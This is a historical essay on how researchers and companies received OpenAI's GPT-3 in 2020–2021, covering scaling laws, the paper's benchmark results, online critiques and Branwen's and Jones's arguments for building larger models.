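# How machine learning researchers and companies received GPT-3, 2020 to 2021

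## GPT-3 and what was believed about scale before it

GPT-3 is a language model, a computer program that predicts and generates text. OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, described it in a paper in May 2020 and began renting it to outside developers in June. It had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside such a program, about ten times as many as any earlier model of the same type. Its design was otherwise mostly that of GPT-2, which OpenAI had announced the year before. Because little had changed except the model's size and the amount of text and computing used to train it, GPT-3 became a test case for the wider claim that neural networks keep getting more capable as they get larger. Over the next year and a half, researchers, developers and rival laboratories tried the model, argued about it, and in some cases changed their minds about that claim.

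### Language models and prompts

Engineers train a language model by having it predict the next piece of text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and the training procedure then adjusts each parameter slightly so that the piece that actually follows would have been given a higher probability. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), GPT-2 was trained only this way, on 40 gigabytes of internet text. A trained model can also write by picking a likely next piece, adding it to the text and repeating the step. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters.

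Before GPT-3, the normal way to get useful work out of a language model was fine-tuning, or further training on examples of one particular task, such as product reviews marked favourable or unfavourable. Fine-tuning works well, but *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, put the usual requirement at thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples for every new task. Fine-tuned models generally held the best scores on benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions with known answers that researchers use to compare systems.

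Few-shot prompting does without the extra training. A prompt is the text that a user gives a model to continue. A few-shot prompt contains some worked examples followed by an unfinished one:

```
France → Paris
Kenya → Nairobi
Japan → Tokyo
Peru →
```

If a prompt gives three countries with their capitals and then "Peru", a good predictor of text will continue with "Lima", because the first three lines make a capital city the most likely thing to come next. The prompt does not state the task, and the model's parameters do not change. With a different prompt, the same model will translate a sentence or correct its grammar. Brown and colleagues distinguished this few-shot setting from a one-shot setting, with a single worked example, and a zero-shot setting, with only an instruction in ordinary language. They did not settle whether a model learns a task from the examples or merely recognises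 one that it met in training. In the capitals example it must be mostly recognition, since three lines about other countries contain no information about Peru.

### What people expected of size in early 2020

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and learned from 8 million web pages. Without any fine-tuning it could answer questions, summarise and translate with limited success, though OpenAI described the scores as "far from state-of-the-art". The company argued that because ordinary text contains examples of tasks such as translation, a program that predicts text more accurately should also get better at those tasks, and that more data and computation ought to help. OpenAI at first withheld the full model for fear of misuse and published it in stages. By the last stage, OpenAI acknowledged, others had already released larger models.

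Language models grew quickly in the two years before GPT-3. The first GPT, from June 2018, had about 100 million parameters. Models with 8 billion and 11 billion followed GPT-2, and in February 2020 Microsoft announced one with 17 billion in *Turing-NLG* (2020), calling it the largest ever published. Microsoft wrote that bigger models with more varied training data had done better across many tasks and had needed fewer examples of each. It concluded that one large shared model would be more efficient than a new model for each task. Its engineers still fine-tuned Turing-NLG, using about four million examples for summarisation alone, and they showed it only to a small group of academics.

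Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues had quantified the expectation in January 2020, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. The team, mostly at OpenAI, trained many models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and measured the loss, which is the average error in predicting unseen text. When neither data nor training time was the bottleneck, the loss followed a fitted formula, or scaling law, $L(N) = (N_c/N)^{0.076}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $N_c$ is a constant. The formula implies that doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95, and a hundredfold increase multiplies it by about 0.70, so the gains are predictable, but each further gain of the same size requires a larger increase in parameters. Similar formulas held for the amount of data and computation. Based on these, the team recommended using ten times the computation to train a model about five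 times larger on only twice the data. They expected larger models to do better, but wrote that the trend had to level off eventually. Their formulas began to contradict one another at around a trillion parameters, a figure they thought uncertain by a factor of ten either way. They left it to others to investigate whether a lower loss would bring better results on actual tasks. They also had no theory of why the law held, which *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still treats as an unsolved problem.

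Other researchers thought the returns from this growth were running out. *Experience Grounds Language* (April 2020) argued that adding hardware and data by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward". Part of its evidence was LAMBADA, a benchmark on which a model must supply the last word of a passage, which is hard to guess without reading the whole passage. Going from 8 billion parameters to the 17 billion of Turing-NLG had improved the best score by only 1.5%. That is a fair reading of two data points, and it does not strictly contradict Kaplan and colleagues, whose law predicts only a small gain from a doubling. The disagreement was over whether many small gains in prediction would add up to anything worth the money.

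### The GPT-3 paper

Brown and colleagues set out to answer that by experiment. Several of them had worked on the scaling laws, and according to their list of contributions, Kaplan and McCandlish predicted at the outset that a giant language model would show continued gains. They trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on the same quantity of text to see how each ability changed with size. "GPT-3" usually means the largest of the eight.

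Each model was trained on 300 billion tokens, which are fragments of text that average about 0.7 of a word. About 60% of the mix came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which the team filtered from 45 terabytes of compressed text down to 570 gigabytes. Web pages that Reddit users had linked to made up 22%, two collections of books 16%, and English-language Wikipedia 3%. The team sampled the sources it considered better more often, so training went through Wikipedia about three times but used less than half of the Common Crawl text.

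Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so training GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens took about $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ operations. Engineers express such totals in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is $10^{15}$ operations a second for a day. GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, the 13-billion-parameter model took 268, and GPT-2 took some tens. The balance between model size and data came from the scaling laws. RoBERTa, an earlier model with 355 million parameters, was trained on two trillion tokens. GPT-3 was nearly 500 times larger but was trained on less than a sixth as many tokens.

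The loss kept falling as the law predicted over a further hundredfold range of computation, with at most a slight deviation at the end. Most of the paper is about whether performance on tasks would improve as well, which the scaling laws had left open. The team tested the models on more than two dozen datasets in the zero-, one- and few-shot settings. The few-shot setting normally used between 10 and 100 worked examples, as many as fitted into the 2,048 tokens the model could take in at once. The team never fine-tuned GPT-3. Average accuracy over 42 benchmarks rose with model size in all three settings, and fastest in the few-shot one, though the team cautioned that this average was not a rigorous measure.

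On LAMBADA, the benchmark the sceptics had picked, GPT-3 scored 86.4% with few-shot prompts, against a previous best of 68.0%. Part of the gain came from the format. The test requires exactly one final word, but without examples to show this, a language model also assigns probability to longer continuations. Fill-in-the-blank examples corrected the problem, but only the larger models benefited. The examples raised GPT-3's accuracy by about ten points over its zero-shot score and cut the smallest model's by almost 20%. Some LAMBADA passages were in the training data, but GPT-3's score on the rest was within half a point of its full result.

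GPT-3 did much worse on reading comprehension. On RACE-h, a set of questions from high-school English exams, it scored 46.8%, while the best fine-tuned model scored 90.0%. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49.4%, no better than chance, and rephrasing the prompt did not help. Brown and colleagues noticed that several of the failures involved comparing two pieces of text. They suspected that GPT-3's design was the cause, because it processes text only from left to right, while many of the best fine-tuned models process it in both directions. If they were right, increasing the model's size alone might improve these results only slowly.

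The most striking pattern was in arithmetic. With few-shot prompts, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, along with 80.2% of three-digit additions and 94.2% of three-digit subtractions. Its accuracy fell to about a quarter on four-digit problems and about a tenth on five-digit ones. The 13-billion-parameter model solved two-digit problems only half the time and everything else less than 10% of the time. Memorization does not explain the difference, since the team found only 17 of 2,000 three-digit additions in the training text, and many of the wrong answers looked like a failure to carry a one. Loss had declined smoothly while the ability to do arithmetic appeared rather suddenly, a possibility that Kaplan and colleagues had raised in January. Some of the suddenness may be an artefact, since there was no model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. Enthusiasts could expect a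 larger model to bring more such surprises, though cautious readers could object that nobody had a method for predicting which ones.

Brown and colleagues used human judges to evaluate the news articles. They took 25 headlines from a news site, had each model write an article of about 200 words for each headline, and asked around 80 Americans per model to tell the results from the real articles. Participants were right 86% of the time for a deliberately bad model, 76% for the smallest of the eight models, and 52% for GPT-3, where guessing would give 50%. For one GPT-3 article, about a split in the United Methodist Church, only 12% of judgements were correct. Participants were told not to look anything up, so the experiment measured how plausible the articles were to readers who don't check them, not whether they were accurate. GPT-3 had no access to the events behind the headlines and made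 up the details.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the paper that introduced GPT-3, is more cautious about scale than its results might suggest. It concludes that very large language models "may be an important ingredient" in adaptable, general language systems. It also says that enlarging models that only predict text is likely to run into limits, and may already be doing so. Another method would probably be needed alongside it, such as learning goals from human judgements or training on images.

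### Four kinds of conversion

To say that GPT-3 converted someone to scaling can mean any of four things, each of which leaves a different kind of trace:

1. The person was impressed by GPT-3. The traces are remarks and reviews about what the model could do.
2. The person used it, in an experiment or a product. The traces are applications, papers and customers.
3. The person came to expect that larger models would keep improving. The traces are forecasts and arguments about models that did not yet exist.
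4. The person, or more often the company, spent money on building larger models. The traces are budgets, hardware and the models themselves.

Crediting GPT-3's abilities to its size is different from predicting that larger models will do better still, but the first is easily read as the second. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a yearly survey of the field from Stanford University, attributed "surprising behavior" to GPT-3's size, which is a judgement about one model, not a forecast about the next. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), the record of a workshop on GPT-3 and its successors, separated the two more carefully than most. It reported that the participants as a group found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from a larger model and more data. It attributed optimism that the trend would continue well beyond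 GPT-3 to "several" of them, without giving a number or the views of the rest.

Using GPT-3 is even weaker evidence of a belief in further scaling. A start-up that builds a writing assistant on GPT-3 needs the current model to be good enough to sell, but it needs no opinion about a model ten times the size. Spending money to build a large model suggests more conviction, but a laboratory may also build one because a competitor has one or because its customers ask for it. Showing that GPT-3 changed anyone's mind also requires knowing what they believed before. OpenAI already expected gains from scale in February 2019, and three months before the GPT-3 paper came out, Microsoft had both stated the same expectation and paid for a 17-billion-parameter model. GPT-3 therefore cannot have been what first persuaded either company.

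## First reactions to the paper, May and June 2020

On Thursday 28 May 2020, OpenAI posted the GPT-3 paper, by Brown and colleagues, to arXiv, a public archive where researchers put papers before peer review. It ran no press campaign, whereas for GPT-2 it had written an article for general readers and made news by withholding the full model. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts gigantic GPT-3 language model with 175 billion parameters*, a spokesperson declined to say whether OpenAI would release any version of GPT-3. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new text generator writes sad poems and corrects lousy grammar* (2020), published the next day, said OpenAI had "quietly unveiled" GPT-3 and admitted to having only flicked through the paper's 72 pages. OpenAI's website now has a page dated 28 May with the paper's abstract, but neither news report mentions that page.

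Outsiders could not try GPT-3 until OpenAI opened its API on 11 June. They had only the paper's graphs and tables and some samples of text, so the first arguments were about how to interpret them.

### A disappointed enthusiast

The best-known critical reaction came from nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger who worked in natural language processing. nostalgebraist (2020) wrote two blog posts within days of the paper's release and combined them as *GPT-3: a disappointing paper* on LessWrong, a forum where many members follow AI closely. He objected to the paper, not to language models in general. He ran a Tumblr bot built on GPT-2, had fine-tuned GPT-2 on at least eleven collections of text, and thought that it already had a real, if noisy, grasp of language.

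He began with the name, writing that GPT-3 was "just a bigger GPT-2" and that any of the last three record-sized models could equally have been called GPT-3. All of them were transformers, the type of neural network that Google researchers had introduced in 2017. GPT-2 had arguably been a fundamental advance, because it showed what much larger transformers could do before this was widely known, but by the time of GPT-3 everyone knew it.

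The description of the model is accurate, and Brown and colleagues also presented GPT-3 as the latest in a series of ever larger transformers. The claim that "everyone knew" is more doubtful, since *Experience Grounds Language* had argued only a month earlier that more hardware and data were not the way forward. In a later review of his own post, nostalgebraist dropped the complaint about the name. He also conceded that he had treated it as settled that large transformers are fundamentally like small ones, when this "clearly" was not a consensus. He granted that it was valuable to learn what happens over such a large increase in size, even if the answer is "nothing especially novel".

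nostalgebraist's more serious objections concerned few-shot prompting. If a model really learns a task from its prompt, its score should keep rising as the prompt includes more examples. He found only one graph that plotted scores against the number of examples. It covered SuperGLUE, a benchmark of eight language-understanding tasks, and showed an improvement from no examples to one, followed by "a pretty flat line".

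In his second post he corrected himself, because he had missed a graph on the paper's fourth page. It shows how well models of three sizes remove random symbols from a word, and the largest model benefits far more from additional examples than the smaller ones do. He called this more impressive, but thought it mattered mainly to people who care about benchmark scores and had little bearing on how well the model understood language.

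The paper's own results weaken his argument more than he acknowledged. On the symbol-stripping task, Brown and colleagues reported that GPT-3 got about 8% of the words right with no example, 45% with one and 67% with a hundred, which is far from flat. His reading of SuperGLUE was fairer, since most of the gain there did come from the first few examples. Whether performance stays flat seems to depend on the task, and perhaps it does so where the examples serve only to show what form the answer should take.

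nostalgebraist also doubted that anyone would choose few-shot prompting for practical work. In his experience, a few days spent preparing a dataset for the exact problem beat anything he could do without one. Finding a good prompt takes time as well, the results are generally worse, and the model needs vastly more computation. On accuracy the paper bears him out. With 32 examples per task, GPT-3 averaged 71.8 on SuperGLUE, while the best fine-tuned system, a far smaller model, averaged 89.0. GPT-3 only narrowly beat a fine-tuned version of BERT-Large, a Google model from 2018 with about one five-hundredth as many parameters, which scored 69.0.

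A commenter pointed out that the comparison was uneven, since GPT-3 used less data and did not require a separate trained model for every task. Someone with neither a dataset nor a machine learning engineer also cannot choose the fine-tuned model. nostalgebraist had assumed that OpenAI meant few-shot prompting as a way to study the model, not as a product, and he later wrote that the API had "blindsided" him.

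### Fifty sums

The arithmetic results annoyed him most. Brown and colleagues had put 50 solved problems in each prompt, and nostalgebraist asked what the fiftieth could possibly add to the first forty-nine. He saw two ways in which the model might be doing the sums:

- It might have learned ordinary arithmetic from its training text. In that case the examples can only tell it that arithmetic is wanted, and one or two should be enough.
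- It might be able to work out the rules of any formal system from examples, including a made-up one in which the plus sign means something else. Then the examples would matter a great deal, but this would be a kind of general reasoning that nobody expected from a language model, and the authors did not claim to have found it.

He guessed that "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" meant roughly that the model learns a skill in training and the prompt only calls it up. If so, he argued, arithmetic was a bad test, because nobody who can add needs 50 examples to recognise addition.

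The paper's figures support about half of nostalgebraist's argument. GPT-3 got 76.9% of two-digit additions right with no example and 99.6% with one, so a single example produced almost all of the improvement, as he said it should. But in three-digit addition, one example raised the score from 34.2% to 65.5%, and the other 49 added about 15 points more, which is hard to explain if they only identified the task. The extra examples still need not have taught the model to add. A long run of correct answers may make another correct answer more likely, since a text with fifty correct answers probably had a careful writer. nostalgebraist was therefore right that the experiment could not show a model learning arithmetic from its prompt, though the extra examples did improve its accuracy.

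Some readers drew the opposite conclusion from the same table. One commenter called the arithmetic among the most revolutionary results of the decade and described GPT-3 as "the first ever proto-AGI", an early form of a system that can match people at most intellectual work (artificial general intelligence). Another took GPT-3's improvement when given fifty examples instead of none as near proof of general reasoning, because it came without further training. That does not follow, for the reason just given. nostalgebraist proposed a test that could have separated the explanations, which was to invent an arithmetic with its own rules, put examples of it in the prompt, and see whether GPT-3 did roughly as well as on real arithmetic. No one in the thread reported trying it.

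He also thought the paper gave too little prominence to one of its best results. OpenAI had given GPT-3 the definition of an invented word, such as "farduddle", meaning to jump up and down very fast, and asked for a sentence using it. Developmental linguists give children much the same test, and earlier language models had struggled with it. GPT-3 apparently succeeded six times out of six. OpenAI did not try a larger sample or compare models of different sizes, although it did both for dozens of tasks he found duller.

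### What the curves implied about larger models

Much of the comment thread was about the next model rather than GPT-3. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on AI risk, wrote a reply that was for a time the most upvoted. He thought the GPT-2 paper had predicted that enlarging the same design would bring more impressive and more general abilities, and that the new paper had confirmed this. nostalgebraist did not dispute the facts, but said he would have expected roughly these gains from the trend up to 17 billion parameters and saw no reason to celebrate its continuation.

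The confirmation deserved more credit if it had seemed unlikely beforehand, and some well-informed people had not thought it very likely. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI who became the best-known advocate of scaling, had thought the curves were already beginning to bend. A commenter on nostalgebraist's post had read about the earlier large models but "didn't quite believe it, deep down", and had expected some hidden catch. This commenter's confidence that language models could be scaled up rose from 60% to 90%, and their probability of some form of transformative AI within five years rose from 20% to 30%. Another commenter's probability that existing techniques would lead to superintelligence rose from under 30% to over 60%. These estimates are better evidence that people changed their minds than praise for GPT-3 is, but they come from a forum whose members were unusually ready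 to think in such terms.

A commenter called dxu raised a different objection, that nostalgebraist was confusing how useful a result is with how much can be learned from it. Few-shot prompting might be impractical in 2020, but the results could still show that larger models would be good at it. The distinction is sound, and nostalgebraist more or less accepted it. He replied that the paper did not show a clear trend towards much better few-shot performance, which would have impressed him more.

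His evidence was an appendix with a separate graph for each task. He wrote that on many of them, the few-shot curve was mostly flat by 175 billion parameters and still well below the fine-tuned models. He put most of the reading comprehension tests in this group, along with questions about everyday physics, the word-meaning test on which GPT-3 had scored no better than chance, and ANLI, a deliberately difficult test of whether one sentence follows from another. He found several other graphs too noisy to read. He granted that the trend looked better for science questions, translation and filling in missing words. dxu listed eight tasks in reply on which the smaller models had made little progress before a sudden improvement, and compared these jumps to phase changes in physics. nostalgebraist wrote that this had seemed a fair point until he looked at the graphs again and saw only noise from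 too little data.

Neither dxu nor nostalgebraist was right about every task. One of dxu's examples was CB, which asks whether a writer is committed to a claim. The few-shot score rose from 66% for the 13-billion-parameter model to 82% for GPT-3, but the test had only 56 questions, so the rise amounts to nine answers. The smaller models' scores had gone up and down by similar amounts, so nostalgebraist was right to distrust the result. He was wrong about ANLI, at least in its hardest round, where every smaller model had scored about 33%, the score expected from guessing, and GPT-3 scored about 40% on 1,500 questions. A difference of that size is very unlikely to be noise, and because only the largest model scored above chance, performance had not levelled off.

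The word-meaning test suggests another problem with the argument. When models of every size score at chance, they may lack the ability, or the prompt may fail to draw it out. Brown and colleagues had tried other wordings without success, but according to a later comment in the thread, Matt Brockman, a GPT-3 user, had closed half the gap on this test by rewriting the prompt, without fine-tuning. Some of the flat curves in the appendix may therefore reflect the prompts as much as the models' abilities.

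dxu also insisted that nobody could have predicted the shape of these curves in advance. That is a reasonable complaint against a critic who says afterwards that he is not surprised, but it weakens dxu's own hopes for larger models just as much.

### Was the paper ignored?

In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (Branwen, 2022), Branwen recalled that the paper had come out "to no fanfare and much scoffing" and that nostalgebraist's verdict "was the consensus". His earlier account was a little different. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (Branwen, 2020), which grew out of the commentary in his newsletter *May 2020 News* (2020) and which he has since revised, he complains of "remarkably little interest from researchers" and describes the announcement as having "sunk almost without a trace". The evidence from the time goes against both the claim that few people noticed the paper and the claim that most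 were disappointed by it, though more clearly against the first.

The technology press picked the paper up almost at once. Besides VentureBeat and The Next Web, the trade site Synced carried a report, Yuan (2020), in *OpenAI Unveils 175 Billion Parameter GPT-3 Language Model*, dated 29 May. On 3 June Chuan Li, the chief scientist of Lambda, a company that rents out computers for machine learning, published a technical summary. Li, in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, estimated that training GPT-3 would cost $4.6 million even at the lowest cloud price then available. Programmers and researchers also discussed the paper at length on Reddit and on Hacker News, a forum popular with software developers. Lambda's *GPT-3 A Hitchhiker's Guide* collected the votes and comments later that summer:

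| Subject of the discussion | Site | Points | Comments |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| The GPT-3 paper | Hacker News | 431 | 291 |
| The GPT-3 paper | Reddit | 271 | 113 |
| Li's summary | Reddit | 408 | 207 |
| nostalgebraist's post | Hacker News | 142 | 80 |

The paper's thread on Hacker News drew more votes than the 291 that Branwen's essay received there in July, when demonstrations of GPT-3 were spreading widely online. So the paper got attention from people who read about machine learning on the internet. The votes are a poor guide to their opinion of it, since a vote may mean only that the subject is interesting. Some comments on Li's summary, for example, were about whether the cost estimate was really an advertisement for Lambda.

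nostalgebraist's post is itself weak evidence for a consensus of disappointment. He told commenters that he had taken a critical tone because he expected "a lot of hype" and wanted to head it off, which is a strange thing to attempt if everyone already agrees with you. The post did badly by the standards of his earlier ones. One reader noticed the large number of downvotes and urged him not to be discouraged, and Branwen himself compared him to "Reviewer #3", the proverbially unreasonable referee of academic papers. On LessWrong, at least, the disappointed view was the unpopular one.

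On 10 June, the day before the API opened, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural network research, wrote on Twitter that extrapolating GPT-3's "spectacular performance" suggested that "the answer to life, the universe and everything" was just 4.398 trillion parameters. The number is a joke about Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, in which the answer is 42, since 4.398 trillion is 2 to the power of 42. It shouldn't be read as Hinton's forecast of how large a model needs to be, or even as a sign that he expected scaling to continue, because he may have been gently mocking people who extrapolate. The word "spectacular" is better evidence of his opinion, and it shows that a very senior researcher thought well of GPT-3 within two weeks of the paper's release.

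Less prominent readers were divided. *GPT-3 Slaps Knees* (2020), a developer's blog post from the week after the release, cheerfully introduced the model as a "much bigger and better version" of GPT-2. A member of the forum run by fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning, found the paper disappointing for a reason unrelated to the merits of scaling. In *GPT-3 paper review*, the member complained that such a long paper explained little about the model or its training, including how OpenAI split the work between machines.

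The scoffing that Branwen described did happen. Guy Van den Broeck, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, compared GPT-3 to a very tall skyscraper built by an oil-rich country. He told VentureBeat, in remarks that Mind Matters (2020) reprinted in July, that a lot of money and engineering goes into such a building but there is "no scientific advancement per se". He expected academics and companies to be happy to use large language models, but did not think they would fundamentally change progress in AI. His objection is close to nostalgebraist's first one, and a better benchmark score would not resolve it, because it is about what counts as science.

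One referee at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, called the GPT-3 paper "a seminal paper" that significantly advanced understanding of what was possible. According to the conference's summary of the reviews, GPT-3 fell short of the best existing results on most tasks, but the paper was novel because it showed how well one model could do on so many different tasks with few examples or none. The summary listed the difficulty of reproducing the work as a limitation, since hardly anyone else could afford the computation. The referees worked over the summer, so the API demonstrations may have influenced them.

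However, R. Thomas McCoy, now a linguist at Yale, told Quanta Magazine in 2025 that the paper was like the last episode of *Game of Thrones* because "everyone had just read" it and was gossiping about it. He was speaking five years later and gave no month, so he may have been thinking of July, after the demonstrations, or of conversations among a small circle of colleagues. His comparison is also consistent with Branwen's account of scoffers, since many people who talked about that episode hated it.

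## The essays that argued for scaling, and the replies to them

Gwern Branwen made the fullest case for building much larger models in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. He treats GPT-3 as evidence for an old and unpopular theory that intelligence comes from simple units and simple learning rules applied to varied experience on a large enough scale. He had been highly sceptical of the theory when he first became interested in AI in the 2000s, but in 2020 he wrote of its advocates that "I was wrong and they were right". He said the theory had looked more plausible to him every year since 2010, so GPT-3 strengthened a belief he already partly held.

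*The Scaling Hypothesis* began as newsletter commentary, and Branwen kept adding to it for years. In *July 2020 News* (2020), he told subscribers that he had "considerably expanded" it. But readers often cite the essay as a forecast from May 2020, and one online bibliography dates all of it to 28 May. Some passages are dated, from October 2020 to October 2025. For others, the only evidence of when they were written is the events and papers they mention.

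### The blessings of scale

Branwen began by pointing out how crude GPT-3 was. OpenAI had used a design from early 2018 and trained it only on text, with a training set small enough to fit on a laptop. The loss still fell along the predicted curve. He reasoned that improved designs would perform better and that much larger models were affordable. Training GPT-3 had taken only about twice the computation of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program. He thought that models with trillions of parameters would need thousands of processors and cost between $10 million and $100 million. This is probably among the oldest material in the essay, because a neighbouring passage describes Jukebox, a music model that OpenAI released at the end of April 2020, as having appeared "just weeks ago".

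He then places GPT-3 in a wider pattern he calls the blessings of scale. As networks, datasets and tasks get larger, training becomes more stable, the networks generalise better, and problems that were impossible at a small scale may become straightforward. In one of his examples, a program that trains on a few hundred levels of a video game masters those and gets worse at others, but one that trains on thousands begins to handle new levels.

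Branwen's explanation is that "neural nets are lazy". A large network can represent a vast number of partial solutions, and training first finds the ones that take up the least space. A network could probably memorise tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general procedure for addition would need. The internet contains far more sums than that, so with enough data the general procedure takes up less space than memorising. Branwen cites a 2021 paper here, so this version of the explanation is later than the first reactions to GPT-3.

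The pattern is real in the cases Branwen lists, but he is an advocate listing successes, and he does not say how often a larger model failed to help. He also uses "scale" to cover several things. In the video game example, it refers to the number of levels, not the size of the network. The arithmetic example also fits his argument poorly, because a model that had learned a general procedure should not have failed on nine out of ten five-digit sums, as GPT-3 did. Branwen replies in a footnote that the software that cuts text into tokens splits long numbers in unhelpful ways, and that writing the numbers with commas markedly improved GPT-3's five-digit addition. If so, the paper's test understated what the model had learned, though he does not say by how much.

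### Why predicting text might require understanding it

The central argument of *The Scaling Hypothesis* concerns what a model has to learn in order to predict text well. Branwen measures the loss in bits per character, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. His figures are illustrations, taken from watching small networks learn to write one character at a time:

| Loss (bits per character) | What the model has learned |
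|---:|---|
| 8 | Nothing: every possible character is equally likely |
| about 5 | How common each letter is, and how often a space comes |
| 3 to 4 | Spelling and punctuation |
| just under 3 | Which words tend to occur near each other |
| about 2 | Enough grammar for sentences to start making sense |
| 1 to 2 | Enough to sound human for a few sentences |
| about 0.7 | Everything a person uses to predict text |

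The gains start out large and easy, then get smaller and require more understanding. Branwen's example is the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". If a model hasn't learned which pronouns go with which names, "he" and "she" are equally likely, which adds one bit to its loss on the sentence. The sentence has 73 characters, so learning to predict the right pronoun lowers the average loss by about 0.014 bits per character. A reader would notice the wrong pronoun at once, but it barely changes the loss. Rarer mistakes, such as a character who is alive in one sentence and dead ten sentences later, add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character.

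He therefore argues that the last fractions of a bit are the most valuable. Once a model has learned everything easy, it can improve only by learning harder things, such as cause and effect, people's motives and common sense. He compares this to human lives. Nearly everyone can pick up a mug or climb stairs, and people differ mainly in a few rare decisions, one of which may put them in prison. He asks on what grounds anyone could deny that a model understood if it predicted every text as well as a person does.

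The argument is strong as a claim about a perfect predictor but weaker as a forecast, because the same arithmetic can support the opposite conclusion. If common sense improves prediction by only a ten-thousandth of a bit, training puts very little pressure on the model to acquire it, and nobody can tell from a falling loss when it will. The target is also uncertain. Branwen puts human performance at about 0.7 bits, but he quotes a paper that gives Claude Shannon's 1951 estimate as between 0.6 and 1.3.

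Branwen raised much of this himself, in a passage he had written by July 2021. He wrote that the argument was "logically impeccable" but had never convinced him, and that it felt like a magic trick. Computer science has other methods that would produce intelligence in theory but need a computer larger than the universe. Predicting text might have been just as impractical, requiring more text than exists, networks many orders of magnitude larger, or an entirely different design. GPT-3's results changed his mind, and he wrote that "apparently, it would've worked fine". GPT-3 is therefore his main evidence, and the theory mainly explains why the improvement might continue.

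### How far the curve would go

To estimate what a larger model would achieve, Branwen used the formula that Brown and colleagues had fitted to their own models:

$$L = 2.57 \times C^{-0.048}$$

Here $L$ is the loss per token and $C$ is the training computation in petaflop/s-days. The formula gives a loss of 1.73 for GPT-3, for which $C$ is 3,640, and 1.24 for a model trained with a thousand times as much computation, a reduction of 28%. Branwen wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3, and asked what a further reduction of about 30% would bring if the halving had brought so much.

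The halving is a mistake. Branwen took GPT-2's perplexity to be about 10. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, and the loss is its logarithm. He used the base-2 logarithm of 10, which is 3.32, but Kaplan and colleagues reported losses in natural logarithms, and the formula only makes sense with those. With the base-2 value, the formula would imply that a model could reach GPT-2's loss with 0.005 petaflop/s-days of training, or about seven minutes on a machine that does a petaflop a second. GPT-2 actually took some tens of petaflop/s-days. With the natural logarithm of 10, which is 2.30, the formula gives about ten petaflop/s-days, which is at least close.

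On the same scale, then, the loss fell from 2.30 to 1.73, or by 25%. Even this comparison is rough, because OpenAI measured the two losses on different collections of text. In a footnote Branwen gives perplexities for both models on two shared tests, and their natural logarithms allow a fairer comparison:

| Test text | GPT-2 loss | GPT-3 loss | Reduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Each model's own validation text | 2.30 | 1.73 | 25% |
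| Penn Treebank, mostly newspaper articles | 3.58 | 3.02 | 16% |
| LAMBADA, with no examples in the prompt | 2.15 | 1.10 | 49% |

The loss did halve on LAMBADA, but that test scores only the last word of each passage. On ordinary running text, the loss fell by between a sixth and a quarter. The correction helps Branwen's argument in one respect, because he had presented the next improvement as smaller than the last, when by his own formula it would be at least as large. However, the next step would take a thousand times as much computation, whereas going from GPT-2 to GPT-3 took roughly a hundred times as much.

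In the same footnote, he estimates when a model would predict text as well as a person, though he calls the extrapolation irresponsible. He assumes that GPT-3's loss is about twice a human's, which puts the human figure at 0.86, and calculates that a model would need 2.2 million times GPT-3's computation to reach it. If the computation used in the largest projects kept doubling every 3.4 months, it would reach that amount in 2027. Training the model would cost about $10 trillion at 2020 prices, or about $1 billion by 2038 if training kept getting cheaper at the same rate.

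These dates depend heavily on the assumed human score. If it were 1.0 instead of 0.86, the formula would require about 95,000 times GPT-3's computation, about 1/23 of what it requires at 0.86. Branwen also had little evidence for his figure. OpenAI had given a human perplexity for LAMBADA without citing a source, and he could not find one.

He made more cautious claims about a model's abilities than about its loss. In his own list of questions and answers, he asked what a model with a loss of 1.24 could do and answered "I don't know", adding that as far as he knew nobody else did either. In a December 2020 note, he complained that almost no researcher would say publicly which abilities would appear at one, ten or a hundred trillion parameters.

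### Money, hardware and conviction

Scott Alexander, whose blog Slate Star Codex was popular with technology workers, wrote about the disagreement on 10 June 2020. In the post, also released in audio as Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *The Obligatory GPT-3 Post* (2020), he described Branwen and nostalgebraist as smart people he broadly trusted on AI who disagreed "pretty strongly" about what GPT-3 implied. He wrote that he did not know enough to decide between them.

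On 27 July Andy Jones, a machine learning researcher in London, published *Are we in an AI overhang?* (Jones, 2020), an essay on who could pay for larger models. He defined an overhang as a period in which people could already build a transformative AI but had not noticed. He feared that the world was in one, and that GPT-3 would trigger projects a hundred times larger at companies such as Google and Facebook, with "timelines measured in months". Slashdot, a news site for programmers, carried the essay's opening paragraphs.

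Most of his essay is arithmetic. He put the cost of GPT-3 at $5 million for computation and perhaps $10 million for staff. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on equipment and buildings, so he argued that any of them could spend $1 billion on a model a hundred times larger. Waymo, Google's sister self-driving car company, was already raising $2 billion at a time for a product much further from sale.

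The computation might also become far cheaper. The usual estimate for GPT-3 implied about $1,000 per petaflop/s-day, but Jones calculated that the cheapest suitable graphics cards, running at their full rated speed and with their price spread over a year, would bring this down to $25. At that price GPT-3 would have cost about $90,000. He offered the figure only as a lower bound, because he thought that if anyone could achieve it, GPT-3 would have appeared much sooner.

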